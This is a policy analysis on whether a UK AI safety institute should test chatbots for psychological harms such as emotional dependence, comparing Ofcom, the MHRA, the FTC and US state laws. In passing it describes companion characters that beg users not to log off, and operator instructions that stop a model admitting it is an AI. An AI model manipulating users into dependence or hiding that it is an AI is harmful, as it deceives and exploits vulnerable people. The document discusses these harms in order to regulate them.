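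The medicines regulator, the MHRA, covers software that counts as a medical device. Smakman (2025), in *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms*, points out that this depends on whether the maker intends a medical purpose, so an assistant sold for "wellbeing or emotional support" is unlikely to qualify. If two apps ran the same model and had the same conversations with a depressed user, the MHRA would probably cover only the one sold as a treatment for depression.

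Smakman works at the Ada Lovelace Institute, which examined four imagined cases with the law firm AWO. In one, a wellbeing assistant fails to notice that a user is getting worse and never directs them to professional help. The researchers struggled to find an effective route to compensation in any case. Data protection law entitles users to general information about how a company processes their data, but not to an account of how the assistant worked in their case. Courts have not settled how much care a developer owes its users.

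### What changed after July 2026

The break-up of the technology department left these laws in force but changed which ministers are responsible for using them. Narayan, who had been responsible for chatbots in June, became minister for AI in the Cabinet Office and the business department. Online safety went to Lisa Nandy's culture department, which also took on disinformation and already had youth policy, according to the UK government. In *What will the UK tech ministry's abolition mean for policy and regulation?*, Howse and Figueiredo (2026) reported warnings that legislation could stall, but also that supporters thought the new structure could eventually help coordinate technology policy across government.

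The culture department's early announcements dealt with other dangers. In September Nandy promised a law requiring phones and tablets to protect children from taking, sharing or viewing nude images (Hansard, *Online Safety*, 2026). In November Murray's *Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice* (2026) put forward stronger measures against child sexual abuse, grooming and terrorism. In October Woodhouse still described the Online Safety Act as covering search engines and services where users share content, so the wider coverage of chatbots does not seem to have been in force by then. Regulations under the schools Act should follow by mid-2027.

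This leaves adults with little protection. The plans for under-18s don't cover a 40-year-old man who has stopped seeing his friends because of a companion app, and the duties on illegal content and the medical device rules probably don't either. An institute could study his problem, but only Parliament could give a regulator the power to do much about it.

### What Ofcom can find out for itself

Ofcom already tests chatbots. Its *Transparency notice* (2026) describes research on services including ChatGPT, Grok, Snapchat's My AI and the companion app Talkie. Staff create accounts for fictional adults and fictional children aged 13 to 17, send prompts according to a fixed plan, and record the replies and safety features. They expected to finish by the end of 2026.

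Ofcom also surveys the public. Its *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reports that two-thirds of adults use them too, and that both groups turn to chatbots for companionship. On the same day in November, Ofcom published *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a discussion paper on what AI companions could mean for online safety.

This work weakens any claim that only an AI safety institute can test chatbots. But fictional accounts, like simulated users, can't show how a product affects people. Ofcom's staff also see the finished product after its release. The UK institute's month-long trial could identify a cause because the researchers altered the model internally. Ofcom could commission such a trial, but it would need to hire or borrow people who can alter models this way.

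There are doubts about how much Ofcom achieves with its powers. At a hearing of the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, the chair cited Ofcom's own finding that children's exposure to harmful content had not changed significantly nine months after the Act's child safety duties began (*The Online Safety Act*, 2026, uncorrected transcript). Nine months is a short time for such a large change, and the finding concerns online content in general. Still, an institute that gave Ofcom good evidence on chatbots could not assume that anything would improve soon. A witness told a UK Parliament committee that the country's regulators in general were "not well resourced or empowered to address AI".

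### The Federal Trade Commission and the American states

In the United States, the work falls mainly to the states and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. The FTC can sue companies for unfair or deceptive practices, so a company whose chatbot claimed to be a licensed therapist would be an obvious target. It can also order companies to answer questions without first accusing them of anything. In September 2025 it asked seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the owner of Character.AI, how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. Such orders give the FTC access to studies that outsiders never see, but only on the questions the companies chose to study.

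State legislators have moved faster. *AI Chatbots* (JCOTS, 2026), a study by the Virginia legislature's technology commission, counted almost 100 chatbot bills in more than 30 states that year. By the end of July, 16 states had passed laws, most of them aimed at emotional harms such as dependence, self-harm and delusions. California's SB 243, enacted earlier, in October 2025, requires companion chatbots to have suicide prevention procedures, to tell users that they are talking to an AI and to remind minors regularly. The governor vetoed a second bill that would have restricted minors' use of companion chatbots, arguing that young people need to prepare for a world full of AI. The Bennett School doubts that such disclosure does much, and quotes a user who knew her companion was an AI but was certain that the relationship was real.

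American law concentrates on children partly because a White House order discouraged states from passing burdensome AI laws but made an exception for child safety. JCOTS found documented emotional harm among both adults and minors, but limited scientific evidence on how minors use chatbots. Legislators are writing the strictest rules for children, whom scientists have studied least. That may be a reasonable precaution, since children are probably more vulnerable, but it leaves adults less protected in the US, as in Britain.

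The commission favours legislation even though it found little evidence that particular design features cause harm across the population. It bases this preference on experience with social media, where voluntary promises by companies mostly failed and a lack of public data delayed action. Its members want laws that address the worst harms now and require companies to disclose enough data for researchers to learn more. On this view, governments should not wait for an institute to finish its trials.

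| Body | Testing models or products | Trials on users | What it can make a company do |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Yes, before release if the company agrees | Yes, and has run several | Nothing |
| Ofcom | Yes, on released products | Could commission them | Reduce risks the Act covers, or pay a fine |
| MHRA | Mainly reviews makers' evidence | Oversees trials that makers run | Meet medical device rules, if the product has a medical purpose |
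| US centre | Yes, for national security | Outside its remit | Nothing |
| FTC | Mainly obtains companies' own tests | Not its usual work | Answer questions; stop unfair or deceptive practices, through legal action |
| US states | Mainly rely on disclosure by companies | Could pay universities to run them | Follow state chatbot laws |

### Why an institute might be the right body

Judging by the table, one reason to involve an institute is that the bodies that can punish a company know little about what happens inside a model. The UK institute knows a good deal about this, though it can't punish anyone. Computer Weekly reported that Narayan defended the institute in general terms, saying it gives the government the scientific skill to understand AI systems as they develop and not only afterwards. He was speaking about the Trends Report, which covered emotional dependence as well as security.

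Early access matters as well as expertise. If a company gives the institute a model to test for cyber skills, the institute's staff could also run a few hundred simulated conversations with people in distress. They could tell the developer about a dangerous reply while it could still retrain the model, whereas Ofcom would find the problem after millions of people had started using the model. But if the company allows only a week for testing, staff may have to drop other tests to fit these in.

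JCOTS sees no meaningful policy distinction between companion apps and general chatbots that people use for company, because the harms come from the underlying models and design features that both share. This is also an argument for an institute, though JCOTS does not use it that way. If JCOTS is right, a public body that examined a dozen leading models would learn something about thousands of products. The argument is only partly right, because testing a model alone would miss the features and instructions that companies add to it. The Trinity researchers found companion apps that reward users with "relationship" levels, and a single instruction from an operator can stop a model from admitting that it is an AI.

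The Virginia commission also complains about the lack of independent safety testing, and an institute that recruits its own volunteers need not rely on a company's figures. University researchers are independent too, and have run good trials of how ordinary products affect loneliness. An institute is unusual because it has both independence and inside access. These can conflict, because the companies that provide the access make the products the institute might criticise.

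### The cost to an institute's other work

The strongest objection to giving this work to the UK institute is that it would compete for skilled staff. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called the institute an internationally recognised centre of expertise, but warned that its work has depended on access to talent, which the government must protect. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the staff's work in October included evaluating the latest generation of models and planning, with the National Cyber Security Centre, how Britain should respond to serious incidents involving AI agents. Such an incident could spread faster than the emergencies governments usually prepare for, and few people know how to deal with one.

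Much of the work on chatbots needs different people from the security work. A psychologist who designs a loneliness trial would not otherwise be testing models for help with biological weapons. The two kinds of work do compete for engineers who alter models and build test software, for computing and for managers' attention. A small team that borrowed two engineers might be acceptable, but a programme that needed twenty would seriously weaken the security work.

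Another worry is that companies might retaliate. The committee noted that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that in 2024 another committee of MPs wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused the institute early access. If a trial found that a company's best-selling chatbot made people lonelier, the company might become less helpful when the institute next wanted to test for weapons risks. This worry rests on companies' incentives, and the institute already publishes embarrassing results about safeguards. It can also do much of the psychological work without permission, by using open models, as its month-long trial did, or by paying for ordinary subscriptions.

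A legal right of access would reduce the problem, but the one now before Parliament may not help with chatbots. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, described a new clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their platforms. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* presents the October amendment as a way to understand AI cyber incidents and prevent a repeat. An official who tried to use such a power to investigate emotional dependence could expect a court challenge.

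Research on persuasion could also draw an institute into disputes about free speech. Kyle promised in 2025 that the UK institute would not focus on free speech, and Woodhouse notes that critics already accuse the Online Safety Act of threatening it. In one case imagined by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a companion gradually moves a user towards more intolerant political views. Government scientists testing for that would have to decide which views count as intolerant, but they could test whether a companion's pleas to stay make users lose sleep or friends without judging anyone's opinions. JCOTS similarly recommends rules about design features instead of content. So the speech objection applies less to dependence than to political persuasion, which the UK institute has already studied.

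Duplication is a more practical concern. The Joint Committee on Human Rights complains in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that many British regulators deal with some AI harms and no single body coordinates them. It wants an AI Bill and a new regulator. If Ofcom and the institute both test how ChatGPT answers a suicidal teenager, the public pays twice for much the same information. Each would learn something the other needs if Ofcom tested the finished product and the institute ran a trial to find out which design features cause harm. But someone would have to settle that division, and the two bodies now answer to different ministers.

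### Four places to draw the line

These arguments point to different boundaries for an institute's work. There are four main options:

- **Exclusion.** The institute leaves everyday psychological harms to other bodies.
- **Full inclusion.** The institute treats these harms as part of its remit, like any other risk.
- **A frontier test.** The institute studies them only where they depend on the most advanced capabilities or would help it understand severe risks.
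- **Support.** The institute supplies methods and grants, and regulators lead.

Three examples show how the rules differ. In the first, a small company runs a companion app for adults on a two-year-old open model, and the character begs users not to log off. In the second, a leading developer is about to release a model that is far more persuasive than its predecessor. In the third, a company updates a popular chatbot, and conversations mentioning suicide double within two weeks.

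| Rule | Companion app on an old model | More persuasive new model | Sudden rise in crisis conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | No action | Tests only for security threats, such as foreign propaganda | No action |
| Full inclusion | Studies the app and its users | Tests for security threats and for harm to ordinary users | Investigates, if it hears of the rise |
| Frontier test | Probably no action | Tests before release | Unclear until someone knows the cause |
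| Support | Gives Ofcom test conversations or funds a study | Advises regulators, who see the model only after release | Helps Ofcom compare the old and new versions |

Exclusion is close to the US centre's present position. It keeps every specialist on security and avoids most arguments about speech, but it relies on someone else to do the work. In Britain, no public body clearly has both the power and the expertise to deal with the companion app. Under this rule, testers would also measure how well the persuasive model could spread a hostile state's propaganda but not whether it talks ordinary users into bad medical decisions, which is strange because a slightly larger trial could measure both.

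Under full inclusion the institute would study the companion app, but it could not make the developer change it. Such apps are so quick to build that several imitators might appear before a month-long trial had finished. The institute would also become responsible for crises it could not reliably detect, because companies hold the conversation logs. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the lack of mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. California will require companion chatbot operators to report their crisis referrals from 2027, but only once a year, which is too slow to catch a rise in crises over a fortnight. Full inclusion also gives managers no guidance on how much effort to spend, so they could move staff away from less visible dangers after a few alarming news stories.

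The frontier test resembles a proposal in the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* to strengthen existing regulators and limit any new regulator to safety issues that are specific to frontier AI and cut across sectors. The test works well for the persuasive model if the institute defines "frontier" by what a model can do rather than its size, since training can make a small model highly persuasive. It works badly for the companion app because the app's model is old, so the test probably excludes its users, who may be suffering more than anyone else in the three examples.

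A researcher could still bring the app within the frontier test by arguing that studying people's attachment to it would show how a more dangerous system might get people to obey it. The test could then admit almost any everyday harm or almost none, depending on whether the person applying it accepts the test-bed argument. To limit this, the institute could require researchers to name the severe risk in advance and say what result would change the institute's view of it.

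The frontier test is least useful in the crisis example. Conversations about suicide might have doubled because the updated chatbot encourages despair, because it is better at getting people to talk, or because a celebrity's death was in the news. The institute would have to investigate to find out whether advanced capabilities were involved, but the rule would require it to know that before starting. The rule could make an exception for a quick first look, in which staff run the same scripted conversations on the old and new versions. This could show within days whether the chatbot's replies had become worse.

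Having the institute support regulators makes better use of Ofcom's legal powers and leaves most of the institute's specialists where they are. The main weakness is that regulators can lead only where they have legal authority. Ofcom might receive excellent evidence about the companion app and still have no power to stop a character from begging adults to stay. The arrangement also fails for the persuasive model before its release, when only the developer and the institute can test it. In a crisis, a new grant would arrive months too late, so the two bodies would need to agree beforehand on test conversations, contacts and data sharing.

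*Establish the AI Security Institute as a statutory body*, a UK Parliament public petition, proposes that the institute support regulators more closely by placing teams inside them, and that it have legal authority to evaluate models before release. The petition attracted nine signatures, but placing staff inside Ofcom could give the regulator people who know how to alter a model and teach the institute what evidence a regulator needs. A joint team could also investigate a sudden rise in crisis conversations without first settling which body was in charge. It still could not help the adult users of the old companion app unless Parliament extended the law to cover how such apps are designed.
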